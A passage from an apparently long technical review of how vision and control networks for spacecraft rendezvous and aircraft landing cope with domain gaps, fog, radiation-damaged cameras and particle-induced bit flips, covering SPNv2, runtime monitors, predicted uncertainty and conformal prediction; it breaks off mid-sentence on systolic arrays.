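In 2021, Park and colleagues found that KRN's scores were spread similarly on the 25 flight images and the laboratory images. They took this as a sign that the laboratory is a reasonable substitute for space. Later results from Park and D'Amico are harder to reconcile with that. On sunlamp, a network called HRFormer-S had a lower error than another, ResMLP-S24 (10.6 degrees against 18.7), but on the flight images its error was much higher (37.9 degrees against 2.2).

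Chance may explain part of this, since estimating the satellite's orientation backwards in a single image adds up to 7 degrees to an average over 25. When Park and D'Amico trained one network three times from different random starting points, its average error varied by about 0.3 degrees on lightbox and by about 4 degrees on the flight images. Researchers can use the 25 photographs to identify a network that fails badly in space, but not to rank good ones.

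### SPNv2 and learning during the approach

Park and D'Amico (2022), in *Robust multi-task learning and online refinement for spacecraft pose estimation*, tried to narrow the gap by first varying the training images and then adjusting the network during the mission. In their network, SPNv2, a shared section extracts features from the image and passes them to several output sections. One locates the 11 points, another estimates the pose directly, and a third marks which pixels belong to the satellite. All three tasks depend on the satellite's shape, so training on them together makes the shared section less likely to rely on quirks of the rendering.

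Altering the training images made a larger difference. With only changes in brightness, blur and noise, the rotation errors were 21 degrees on lightbox and 61 on sunlamp. Erasing random patches to imitate deep shadow raised the sunlamp error to 74 degrees. Adding artificial sun flare as well cut the errors to 9 and 27, and giving the satellite random surface textures cut them to 6 and 11. The textures, though unrealistic, forced the network to rely less on surface appearance and more on shape.

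The second stage needs no labels and none of the original training pictures. For each pixel, the network estimates the probability p that it shows the satellite. The adaptation software reduces

L = −Σ p log p

summed over the pixels. L is lowest when every p is close to 0 or 1, so the software pushes the network towards confident answers. It changes only the numbers γ and β in steps of the form

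z′ = γ (z − μ)/s + β

which rescale the activations z after subtracting their average μ and dividing by their spread s. These numbers make up less than 1 percent of the shared section's weights, which keeps the calculation small and limits how far the network can change.

Park and D'Amico tested the adaptation only on laboratory images. After 4,096 images, the larger version's rotation error fell from 8.0 to 5.6 degrees on the lightbox images, but only from 10.4 to 9.8 degrees on the sunlamp images. Its position error fell from 22 to 15 centimetres on lightbox and from 23 to 16 centimetres on sunlamp.

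The main danger is that the software can make the network more confident in a wrong answer. If glare looks slightly more like the satellite than the sky, the network can become certain that it is the satellite. Results for many sunlamp images got worse, even though the average improved. A smaller version of SPNv2, which estimates μ and s from many images, improved at first, but after nearly 8,000 images it scored worse on lightbox than it had before adapting. The larger version, which calculates μ and s separately for each image, did not show this decline.

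The laboratory test was also easier than a real approach because the images arrived in random order. A real camera might photograph the same side of the satellite in the same light for many minutes, and a network that adapted to those images could become worse at others. Adaptation is also slow. Even on a desktop processor, the smaller version took about a second per adaptation step, so 1,024 images would take 18 minutes.

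Before adaptation, the smaller version's rotation error on the 25 flight images was 5.2 degrees, slightly lower than on the lightbox images. Its position error was 1.57 metres, compared with 0.18 metres on lightbox. The satellite was further away in the flight images, but the error was also larger relative to distance, at about 12 percent compared with 3 percent. The flight camera was a different model, which may account for some of the loss. There were too few flight images to test the adaptation.

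Park and D'Amico later proposed training the network on the pose estimates of the spacecraft's navigation filter. The filter can correct an isolated wrong estimate, but it must first converge on the right pose, or the network will learn from wrong labels. A more accurate network at launch reduces that risk, which is one reason they developed a successor, SPNv3, which they trained only on rendered images.

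### Ageing cameras

Space radiation damages the camera as well as the computer. A proton can knock an atom out of place in the sensor's silicon, leaving a defect that releases electrons even in darkness. The resulting signal is called dark current, and a pixel with an unusually high dark current is called a hot pixel. Accumulated radiation dose also raises the dark current across the whole sensor.

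The effect of a hot pixel depends on the exposure. Suppose a pixel can hold 30,000 electrons and dark current adds 20,000 per second. In a 5-millisecond exposure it gains 100 unwanted electrons, which are invisible in most images. In a half-second exposure it gains 10,000, a third of its capacity, and appears as a bright dot in a dark scene. An ageing camera is therefore likely to cause the most trouble in dim light, which requires longer exposures. Church and Nikolian's smaller networks already failed in dim light with an undamaged camera. Cooling the sensor helps a good deal, because dark current roughly doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming.

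Particles also leave marks that vanish by the next frame. A very fast proton frees about 80 electrons per micrometre of silicon. If it skims along a sensor with pixels about 6 micrometres wide, it leaves a faint streak, with about 500 electrons in each pixel. Slower protons and heavy ions leave brighter streaks, which could look like thin antennas.

Resizing a cropped image can increase or reduce the effect of a hot pixel. If a distant target spans 100 pixels and software enlarges it to 448, the size Church and Nikolian use, a hot pixel becomes a spot more than four pixels wide. If a nearby target shrinks from 1,000 pixels to 448, a hot pixel blends with its neighbours and loses about four fifths of its brightness. A hot pixel also stays in the same place in every frame, so if the visiting spacecraft keeps the target centred, it can disturb the same part of the heatmap repeatedly, and a filter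 will not average the error away.

Engineers can subtract a picture taken in darkness, but this does not recover a saturated pixel or correct one that became hot after that picture was taken. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood removes isolated dots but can also erase an antenna one pixel wide.

Pose networks normally train on blur and random noise that change from image to image, as in SPEED+ and SPNv2's training images, whereas hot pixels stay in the same place. Good scores on those images are therefore weak evidence that a network will work with a camera that has spent years in orbit. Park and D'Amico note that a camera's wear is difficult to model before a mission. A useful first test would be to add dark frames from an old camera in orbit to the SPEED+ photographs and count how many pose estimates become wrong by more than 30 degrees.

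### Φ-Sat-1: a network that did run in orbit

The cloud detector on Φ-Sat-1 faced a similar problem because its camera had never flown. *CloudScout*, by Giuffrida, Diana and de Gioia, describes how the developers altered images from Sentinel-2, an Earth-observation mission already in orbit, to resemble the output of the new camera, HyperScout-2. The satellite was to transmit only images with less than 70 percent cloud.

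On test images prepared in the same way, the network was 92 percent accurate, with 1 percent false positives, which are usable images that it would discard. If both figures are shares of all images, the network would make about 80 mistakes in 1,000 images, discarding 10 usable ones and transmitting 70 cloudy ones. The mission required at least 85 percent accuracy and at most 1.2 percent false positives. According to *CloudScout*, difficult scenes included cloud over ice and salt lakes, where cloud and ground are both white.

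These were results on the ground. SatNews (2020) reports that, in orbit, the satellite at first kept every image along with the network's decision so that staff on the ground could check them. ESA (2020) announced that the network had "correctly sorted" the first images into cloudy and clear, but gave no percentage. The announcement is evidence that the network worked with its real camera, but it does not establish whether the 92 percent figure held in orbit or how the network performed over ice.

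The developers could also correct the network after launch by sending new weights. They kept the network under 5 megabytes because the radio link to the satellite was slow. A spacecraft closing on its target may not have time for such an update. Engineers could still use the first part of the method by recording a pose network's estimates during an approach controlled by another system, then comparing them with that system's estimates afterwards.

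## What protects a network against bad weather and bad sensors?

Engineers have no time to retrain a network while a spacecraft is closing on its target or an aircraft is on final approach, so any defence must already be in place when the weather turns bad or a sensor degrades. The earliest defence is in the training data. Later ones depend on which sensors the vehicle carries and on how software checks the network's output in flight.

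### Training on damaged images and varied simulators

The easiest defence is to train the network on degraded images. The software adds noise, blur or haze of random strength to each image and keeps the original label, because these changes don't move the runway in the image. The network then learns to find the runway's corners in many versions of the same picture.

The benefit of training on one kind of damage may not extend to other kinds. Suppose part of a network reports an edge wherever the brightness of two neighbouring patches differs by more than some threshold. A runway marking differs from the asphalt by 100 brightness levels on a clear day and by 10 in fog. Training on fog therefore lowers the threshold below 10, perhaps to 5. In a noisy image, two patches of plain asphalt might typically differ by 14 levels by chance, so a threshold of 5 would produce false edges in about 70 percent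 of places. Training on noise would raise the threshold to about 40, and the network would then miss the marking in fog.

A network can learn to adjust to both conditions only if it trains on examples of both. In the spacecraft tests described earlier, adding artificial shadows to SPNv2's training images raised its errors under the arc lamp, but adding sun flare as well cut them sharply. A good test of general robustness therefore leaves at least one kind of damage out of training and measures whether the network still improves on it.

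For a learned controller, engineers vary the simulator's physics. Each simulated flight gets its own random weight, thrust, drag, control delay and sensor bias, and training reduces the average penalty over all of them. This tends to make the controller more cautious. Suppose it corrects a sideways error by commanding a movement of c times that error, and the aircraft actually moves k times the command. Each step multiplies the error by

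1 − ck

If k is always 1, the best setting is c = 1, which removes the error in one step. If k can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2, that setting is unsafe, because at k = 2 the error changes sign at every step and never shrinks. The best setting for the worst case is c = 0.8, which leaves at most 60 percent of the error after each step. On a normal aircraft, where k = 1, it leaves 20 percent instead of none. The error still grows if k exceeds 2.5.

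A policy that receives the last few seconds of flight data can do better, because it can infer k from how the aircraft responded to earlier commands. But training covers only the conditions that the engineers thought to vary. For example, a simulator that always gives both wings the same lift will not prepare a policy for ice on only one wing.

### Combining cameras with other sensors

Another sensor can sometimes recover an edge that the camera never recorded, but better training cannot, and neither can a network that clears fog from pictures, like the one trained on AIRLAD.

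A thermal infrared camera records heat, so it works in the dark. It also works through smoke and haze, because their particles are mostly smaller than the wavelengths it uses, which are about 8 to 14 micrometres. It helps much less in thick fog, because many fog droplets are at least as large as those wavelengths and scatter the infrared. The camera also shows little contrast between the runway and the grass when they are at nearly the same temperature, as can happen after rain.

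Radar with a wavelength of 3 millimetres passes through fog with little loss, although heavy rain weakens it. It shows less detail than a camera. With an antenna 30 centimetres wide, it can distinguish objects about 0.6 degrees apart, or 10 metres at a distance of 1,000 metres, while the camera in the earlier landing examples has a pixel for every 0.7 metres at that distance. Fog does not affect inertial sensors, but their position errors grow with time.

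To combine two position measurements x₁ and x₂ with independent errors, a navigation filter weights each by its stated uncertainty σ:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose fog makes the camera's position wrong by 50 metres, while the radar's is correct, with a stated uncertainty of 10 metres. If the camera's stated uncertainty is 2 metres, its position gets 96 percent of the weight. The combined position is then 48 metres off, with a stated uncertainty of just under 2 metres. With a stated uncertainty of 50 metres, the camera's position would get 4 percent of the weight, and the combined error would be about 2 metres. A fused system therefore has most of the worst sensor's error when that sensor also has the smallest stated uncertainty. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a filter using their network's uncertainty estimates would give unreliable camera positions too much weight in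 unfamiliar conditions.

If two position estimates differ by 50 metres when they should differ by only about 10, software can detect the discrepancy but cannot determine from those two alone which is wrong. Sensors that appear separate can also share an error. In one version of Klushyn and colleagues' system, the inertial unit supplies the aircraft's attitude for calculating position from the camera. At 3,000 metres, an attitude error of 0.1 degrees would shift the camera-based position by about 5 metres, and the filter would then be comparing two sources affected by the same fault.

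Engineers can also train one network on camera and radar data together. If most of the training flights took place in clear weather, the network may learn to rely almost entirely on the camera. Blanking one sensor at random during training forces the network to use the other.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs during operation and can reject a network's output. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a small runway detector. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic LARD images and tested it on 2,212 others, showing 79 different runways.

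- The position check rejects an image if the aircraft is outside the stated approach path, for example more than 3 nautical miles away or banked by more than 10 degrees.
- The image check measures brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set.
- The activation check compares numbers from the detector's last layer with those recorded during correct detections, and rejects values outside the recorded ranges.

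The team counted a result as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that overlapped the true box by less than 70 percent. The table gives the results per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Position check | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image check | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Activation check | 40 | 162 | 66 |
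| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together the monitors caught 97 errors per 1,000 images, nearly half of the total, but they rejected 408 images to do so. Rejecting 408 images at random would have caught about 82 errors. Among the images that passed all three checks, 18 percent of results were still wrong, down from 20 percent with no monitor. Of the images the activation check rejected, 38 percent contained errors, against about 22 percent for each of the other checks. The position check also enforces the system's limits, so some of its "false" rejections were intended.

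Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images with standard filters. The next table shows how the image check performed, again per 1,000 images.

| Condition | Detector errors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 242 | 89 | 153 | 311 |
| Medium fog | 261 | 199 | 62 | 587 |
| Thick fog | 293 | 281 | 12 | 666 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 386 | 60 | 327 | 134 |
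| Strong noise | 816 | 816 | 0 | 184 |

The check that compares four measurements with their usual ranges missed no errors in strong noise because it rejected every image. It did badly on frosted-glass blur because all four measurements stayed within those ranges in most images. The activation check caught 47 errors in strong noise and missed 769.

The team argues that a high rejection rate is acceptable for damaged images because they are rare. That is reasonable over a year of flying, but fog may last for a whole approach, when the crew most wants help. The team also concludes that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems. The fog results may overstate or understate performance in real landings, because the filter adds haze regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides the far end of the runway first.

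Other checks might do better. Daedalean's detector for unfamiliar images compares the outputs of four networks, and an aircraft could also check the airport's reported visibility. Dario and colleagues' position check could not use weather data because the LARD dataset contains none.

### Predicted uncertainty

A network can learn to estimate the likely size of its own errors. For one coordinate of a runway corner, training can minimise

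L = r²/(2σ²) + ln σ

where r is the actual error and σ the uncertainty that the network predicts. A σ that is too small makes the first term large, and one that is too large raises the second. Over many similar images, the lowest penalty comes when σ matches the typical error.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks this way on 10,093 LARD images and tested them on another 1,261. The network they studied in most detail misplaced corners by 0.8 pixels on average and typically predicted an uncertainty of about 1 pixel. It was slightly overconfident, so the team suggests increasing its uncertainties by about 20 percent.

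Klushyn and colleagues left their trained detector unchanged and added small sections that learn to estimate its uncertainty from its errors. This avoids validating a new detector, and the added sections increased the time per image by about 16 percent on a graphics processor. A network's errors are usually smaller on its training images than in use, so the team rescaled the uncertainties using a separate 5 percent of their images. In familiar conditions, the true corners fell inside the predicted ellipses about as often as predicted.

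The software can also discard uncertain points before calculating a position. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, it kept 83 to 84 percent of the points marking people's joints. That rate may not apply to runway corners, which are easier to tell apart and less often hidden.

Both methods learn from errors on the images available during development. If those images contain no fog, they give the network no examples of large errors in fog, which probably explains the misleading ellipses at Charlotte.

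Valentin and colleagues therefore added a check borrowed from satellite navigation. Software finds the aircraft pose that best fits the four predicted corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that pose. It divides each difference between the predicted and calculated positions by its predicted uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up. A large total means no pose fits the corners well.

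Four corners give eight coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, so two independent comparisons remain. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the chance that the total exceeds x is

exp(−x/2)

A threshold of 9.2 would reject 1 percent of good images. With only three corners, the fit has six coordinates for six unknowns, so it can match them exactly and leave no error to test. Fog that hides one of the four corners could therefore disable the test, unless the inertial system supplies the attitude and reduces the number of unknowns to three.

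The team tested the check by shifting the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's predictions. The totals for these artificial faults were clearly separate from the normal totals. But the check can fail when all the corners are wrong in the same way. If every corner moves the same number of pixels to the left, a small turn of the camera explains the change almost perfectly. A parallel runway of the same size could also pass, because only its location is wrong.

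### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate a margin with a guaranteed success rate. It works with any network and does not assume that errors follow a bell curve. Suppose engineers have a calibration set of 99 landing images that were not used in training, and want a margin that will contain the true position of a runway edge in 90 percent of new images.

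1. They run the network on all 99 images and record the size of each error in pixels.
2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. They multiply the desired coverage by one more than the number of images, which gives 0.9 × 100 = 90.
4. They take the 90th smallest error as the margin. If it is 6 pixels, the system reports each new edge as its predicted position plus or minus 6 pixels.

The calculation uses 100 because the new image is ranked with the other 99. If it comes from the same source as they do, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The error therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and so no larger than the margin.

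Very high coverage needs a lot of data. With 99 images, the highest coverage that gives a finite margin is 99 percent, and a failure rate of one in ten million would need about ten million images. The guarantee is also an average over all landings. If 90 percent of landings are by day and 10 percent at dusk, a margin that always holds by day and never at dusk still achieves 90 percent coverage.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to two detectors trained on 11,546 synthetic LARD images. The test set of 2,315 images included real footage. Later stages of a landing system may search for the runway's corners only inside the detector's box, so the box needs to contain the whole runway. Without conformal prediction, the detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the usual measure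 of overlap, but only about 1 when a correct box also had to contain the whole runway.

The team aimed for 70 percent coverage and divided the permitted 30 percent of failures equally among the box's four sides, allowing 7.5 percent for each. With 99 calibration images, they would use the 93rd smallest error on each side. The resulting margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, and the enlarged boxes contained the runway in 73.9 to 77.1 percent of cases. Coverage exceeded the target because dividing the failures equally is cautious, but about a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway. The guarantee also doesn't cover runways that the detector missed.

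Fog that was absent from the calibration images breaks the guarantee because it makes new images unlike them. If the fog triples every error, only errors that would have been 2 pixels or less in clear air stay within the 6-pixel margin. If 40 of the 99 calibration errors were that small, coverage drops from 90 to about 40 percent. The system still reports a 6-pixel margin and gives no warning of the change.

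*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar drop in a COVID-19 case study that used tabular data instead of images. With a target of 90 percent, coverage was 84 to 99.9 percent on validation data but fell as low as 12 percent in later use. A version that adjusts its margin after each result restored average coverage, though its predictions became much less informative. That version also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction, which is difficult to get during a landing without another accurate source of position.

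If the mix of conditions changes but each condition appears in the calibration set, engineers can give more weight to errors from the conditions that become more common. Suppose 9 of the 99 images are foggy, and half of the new ones will be. Each error on a foggy image then counts 5.5 times, and each error on a clear image counts 0.55 times. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), this weighting restores the guarantee if the engineers know the correct weights and the relation between inputs and true answers has not changed. *KMM-CP* (2026) adds the condition that the calibration data must cover every kind of input that occurs in use. If none of the 99 images were foggy, the engineers would have no foggy-image errors to weight.

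### When to hand over, and to what

Rejecting a bad output is useful only if something else can control the vehicle. A common design pairs a learned controller with a simpler one that engineers can analyse more thoroughly, and the runtime monitor switches between them. Dario and colleagues tested the decision to reject an image but did not test a backup controller.

The switch must happen while the backup can still recover. Suppose a faulty position estimate makes an aircraft drift sideways at 3 metres per second, and the backup needs 3 seconds to stop the drift. If the aircraft can safely stray 20 metres, and it keeps drifting at full speed until the backup stops it, the monitor has less than 4 seconds to act. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes an early prototype that tries to gain time by predicting danger and warning a test pilot.

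Waiting for several rejections in a row, as suggested earlier for sensor-fault alarms, would help only a little here. Dario and colleagues' three monitors together rejected 39 percent of correct results and 48 percent of wrong ones. If frames were independent, five rejections in a row would occur in about 0.9 percent of correct sequences and only 2.5 percent of wrong ones. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so both figures would be higher, but the monitors would still be poor at separating correct results from wrong ones.

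The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false alarm costs F, a missed failure costs M and the estimated chance of an error is p, rejecting the output has the lower expected cost when

p > F/(F + M)

If a missed failure is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should reject any output with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. This assumes that the backup works, because switching to one that the same weather has disabled can be as dangerous as missing a failure.

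| What defeated the network | Backup likely to fail as well | Backup that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | A second camera or the pilot's view of the runway | An instrument landing system |
| Fog while satellite signals are jammed | Satellite navigation | An instrument landing system, or abandoning the approach |
| A pitot tube blocked by ice | A simple controller that uses the same airspeed | Preset pitch and thrust settings |
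| Ice on the wing | A controller with speed limits for a clean wing | A controller with higher minimum speeds |

Camera-based landing is most attractive at airports without an instrument landing system, but that system is also the best backup in fog. Satellite navigation can help at these airports if the signal is reliable and the aircraft has a suitable approach procedure, but the pilot may still need to see the runway before landing.

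The safest backup is often to abandon the landing and climb away. The aircraft can do this without a view of the runway, but it needs enough thrust, a safe airspeed, a path clear of terrain and enough fuel to reach an airport with better weather. A false alarm is therefore much more serious when fuel is low or fog covers the whole region.

A spacecraft approaching a satellite can follow a path that will carry it safely past if its thrusters stop, so it doesn't need images to avoid a collision. This protection ends in the last few metres before docking, when the path has to lead to the satellite.

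## How does a particle strike become a wrong answer?

The protections described so far deal with bad images, bad sensor readings and unfamiliar conditions, but they rely on the computer doing its arithmetic correctly. A particle strike can cause errors in that arithmetic, although most strikes don't change the network's answer. The effect depends on which bit flips, what number the bit belongs to and how the network then uses that number.

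### From a track of charge to a flipped bit

A charged particle passing through silicon knocks electrons loose and leaves a narrow track of free charge. Chips store much of their working data in static memory (SRAM), where each cell has two amplifiers that hold each other in one of two states, representing 0 and 1. If one amplifier collects enough charge from the track, the cell switches to the other state, which flips the stored bit. This is called a single-event upset (SEU), and it does not damage the cell.

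Suppose a cell flips when it collects 1 femtocoulomb, the charge of about 6,200 electrons. A very fast proton frees only about 80 electrons per micrometre, so it will normally pass through without flipping the cell. A slower helium nucleus can free tens of thousands per micrometre and easily flip it. A neutron has no charge, so it frees no electrons directly, but it can hit a silicon nucleus and knock out helium nuclei and heavier fragments that do. According to *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025), neutrons are the main cause of flips on the ground, while protons in space cause them both directly and through such fragments.

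A particle's track can be several micrometres long, and a modern memory cell is well under one micrometre across, so one particle can flip several neighbouring bits. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) stresses that such a multi-bit upset differs from several independent flips. In a network with 9.9 million 8-bit weights, two independent flips would land in the same weight only about once in 11 million cases, but two flips from one particle can easily do so if the chip stores the bits of a weight side by side.

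A particle can also strike the logic that does the arithmetic, where it causes a brief voltage pulse instead of changing a stored bit. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) calls this a single-event transient. The pulse matters only if it reaches a register, a small store for one number, when the register is taking in a new value, which happens once per clock tick. If a pulse lasts a tenth of a nanosecond and the clock ticks every nanosecond, the chance of capture is roughly one in ten, though the logic may block the pulse before it reaches the register. After capture, the register holds a wrong bit, just as if a particle had flipped the bit directly.

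### What the flip does to a number

Networks often store their numbers in 32-bit floating point. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent E and 23 give a fraction F, and for ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/2²³)

For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits changes E to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the value by only about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

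Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, often as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127 with a shared scale. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 50 represents 0.50. Its bits are 00110010. The first bit counts for −128 and the second for 64, so flipping a single bit changes the value by at most 1.28.

| Format | Value before | Bit that flips | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
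| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Sign | −0.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 32-bit floating point | 2.0 | Top exponent bit | 0 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.50 (stored as 50) | First bit (sign) | −0.78 (−78) |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.50 (stored as 50) | Second bit | 1.14 (114) |
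| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.50 (stored as 50) | Last bit | 0.51 (51) |

The effect of a bit flip depends on the original value as well as the bit's position. The same flip turns 0.5 into an enormous number and 2.0 into zero. *TreeFI* (2026) demonstrates this on a small image classifier by fault injection, which means deliberately flipping bits to observe the effect. With the bit position fixed, the loss of accuracy depended strongly on the activation's value before the flip. More flips don't necessarily cause a larger error. Flipping only the sign bit of the 8-bit integer 50 gives −78, while flipping the top two bits gives −14, which is closer to 50.

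Researchers have known since at least 2017 that number formats matter this much. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) injected faults into a simulated chip running four image classifiers. In floating point, almost all wrong classifications came from flips in high exponent bits, especially flips from 0 to 1. Correct values in a network cluster around zero, so their top exponent bit is normally 0 and flipping it makes them huge.

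The team also compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats, which resemble scaled integers. The wide format could represent values up to about 2 million, and the narrow one up to 32. In one network, AlexNet, a fault changed the chosen class 7.19 percent of the time with the wide format and about 240 times less often with the narrow one. The wide format's extra range was of little use to the network and mainly allowed faults to produce larger errors.

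*MRFI* (2023) found a slightly different order of sensitivity in another classifier that used 16-bit floating point. Flipping the sign bit did less harm than flipping the high exponent bits but more than flipping the low exponent or fraction bits, whereas Li's team saw hardly any harm from sign flips.

### How long the error lasts

A flipped activation is usually gone by the next image, but a flipped weight stays until something rewrites it. This doesn't happen routinely, because inference only reads the weights. An aircraft that starts an approach 6 kilometres out at 70 metres per second reaches the runway in about 86 seconds. At ten images per second, a weight that flips at the start of the approach affects about 860 images.

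Even within one image, a wrong number can enter many calculations. If a convolutional layer's output is 320 by 320 values, the layer uses each weight up to 102,400 times. Li and colleagues distinguish faults in the buffers that hold numbers for reuse from faults in the registers between arithmetic steps, where the chip reads each number once. They estimate that in Eyeriss, an experimental chip, faults in some of these buffers could raise the overall failure rate more than a hundredfold.

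Errors in weights don't always outlast errors in activations. If a particle flips a bit in a temporary copy of a weight, the error disappears when the chip reloads the weight from intact main memory. Some activations and inputs stay in memory for more than one step. In the airspeed network described earlier, for example, a flipped bit in a stored sensor reading could affect the estimates for 1.28 seconds.

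A persistent error may also have no effect at first. If a weight changes by δ, its contribution to the next unit changes by δ times the activation it multiplies, which is zero when the activation is zero. If that activation is nonzero only when runway lights are visible, an error that occurs at noon could have no effect until dusk. A quick test after a suspected strike could therefore miss the damage if it used only daytime images.

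### How a network can hide an error

Many networks apply an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a sum should be −0.3 and a fault makes it −5, the output is zero either way. ReLU can also keep a very large error from spreading. A flip in the top exponent bit turns a weight of −0.5 into −1.7 × 10³⁸, but if the weight multiplies a positive activation, the sum is hugely negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so the network loses only that one activation.

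Max pooling also hides errors, because it keeps only the largest value in each small patch, often of four values. Suppose a patch contains 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. A fault that turns 0.4 into −0.88 leaves the result at 0.9, but a fault that turns it into 1.04 changes the result to 1.04. Both ReLU and max pooling are better at hiding errors that lower a value than errors that raise it.

Li's team found that ReLU and pooling together stopped an average of 84 percent of faults in AlexNet from reaching its last layer. AlexNet also has layers that rescale each activation using its neighbours, and faults before those layers rarely changed its answer. About 80 percent of the corrupted values that led to a wrong class lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with about 10 percent of the harmless ones. This difference is the reason for clipping activations, a protection covered later.

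Many of the remaining errors don't change a classifier's answer, because its last step simply picks the class with the highest score. A bit flip that is harmless in clear weather could still cause a mistake in fog, where the top scores may be closer together. If a clear image scores 4.1 for "runway" and 2.6 for "road", a fault must reduce the difference by more than 1.5 to change the answer. A hazy image might score 2.9 and 2.6, so a reduction of just over 0.3 would be enough.

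A network that outputs a position has no such final choice. Suppose its last layer calculates the horizontal pixel position of a runway corner as a weighted sum. If a flip changes one weight by 0.64 and that weight multiplies an activation of 2, the calculated position shifts by about 1.3 pixels. In the earlier landing example, an error of one pixel at 3,000 metres changed the calculated height by about 16 metres. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, explain that networks of this type depend on the exact size of their internal values, while a classifier mostly needs the right value to be the largest.

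Heatmap networks, like those that locate points on a satellite, behave partly like classifiers. If the software picks the cell with the highest value, small errors usually don't change which cell it picks, but an error large enough to create a new peak can move the point right across the image.

### A more significant bit is not always more damaging

Because of this masking, the bit that changes a number most may not change the answer most. Suppose a unit multiplies the weight 0.50 by an activation of 1 and adds −0.30 from its other inputs, so its output is 0.20. If the sign bit of the 8-bit weight flips, the sum becomes −1.08 and ReLU returns zero, an error of 0.20. If the next most significant bit flips instead, the output becomes 0.84, an error of 0.64, which is about three times as large.

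Weng, Meza and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriFI*, tested the rule that a more significant bit does more damage. They used three small networks, one of which compresses data inside a particle detector at CERN, and scored each from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that the rule always holds, and 0 means that it fails as often as it holds. The networks scored 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40. If the score is the share of comparisons that follow the rule minus the share that break it, as its definition suggests, the rule failed in 30 to 38 percent of comparisons.

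The rule still holds on average. In Ma and Bloom's tests on six tasks with numerical outputs, the sign bit accounted for 55.5 percent of the damage, the next bit for 31.6 percent and the other six bits together for 12.8 percent. Protecting the top two bits of every weight is therefore a sensible start, but it leaves some dangerous bits unprotected. Weng's team warns that many methods for finding dangerous bits assume the rule. Their method starts with the most significant bits and changes the order as results come in. It needed 6 to 37.5 times fewer injections than random testing to find half of the sensitive bits.

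### Classes of outcome

Engineers sort the results of a strike by what happens to the output. The examples in this table are for a landing system.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The output doesn't change | A flipped weight multiplies an activation of zero |
| Silent data corruption (SDC) | The output is wrong and nothing signals an error | The confidence score drops from 0.97 to 0.95 |
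| Critical SDC | A silent error changes the decision | The network reports no runway, or marks the wrong one |
| Detected unrecoverable error (DUE) | A crash, hang or flagged error stops the computation | A corrupted memory address crashes the program |
| Single-event functional interrupt (SEFI) | The device loses a function until a reset or restart | The AI chip stops responding to the main computer |

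The last two classes overlap, since a chip that stops responding will usually stop the computation as well. If a backup is ready, either is easier to handle than a critical SDC, because the system detects the failure. But the interruption is still a problem, since an aircraft at 70 metres per second covers 700 metres during a 10-second restart.

Whether an SDC is critical depends on the task. Li's team treated a changed top class as the most serious outcome and separately counted changes of more than 10 or 20 percent in the confidence score. For a network that outputs a position, engineers have to choose how large an error counts as critical. An error of 5 metres may be harmless 6 kilometres from the runway but critical just before touchdown.

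The class of some floating-point faults depends on what the software checks for. If the top exponent bit flips in a number between 1 and 2, the result is either infinity or a special code meaning "not a number", which tends to spread through every later sum that includes it. Software that checks for this code can stop and report an error. Without the check, the network may output nonsense with no warning.

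### Inside a systolic array

Many AI chips do most of their arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running total and pass numbers to their neighbours at every clock tick. This design saves energy because each number travels only a short distance between uses, but it also allows a wrong number to pass from unit to unit.

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, simulated such a chip register by register. Each unit holds one 8-bit weight. The activations enter from the left and move right, and the running totals move down each column. For column c, the chip calculates

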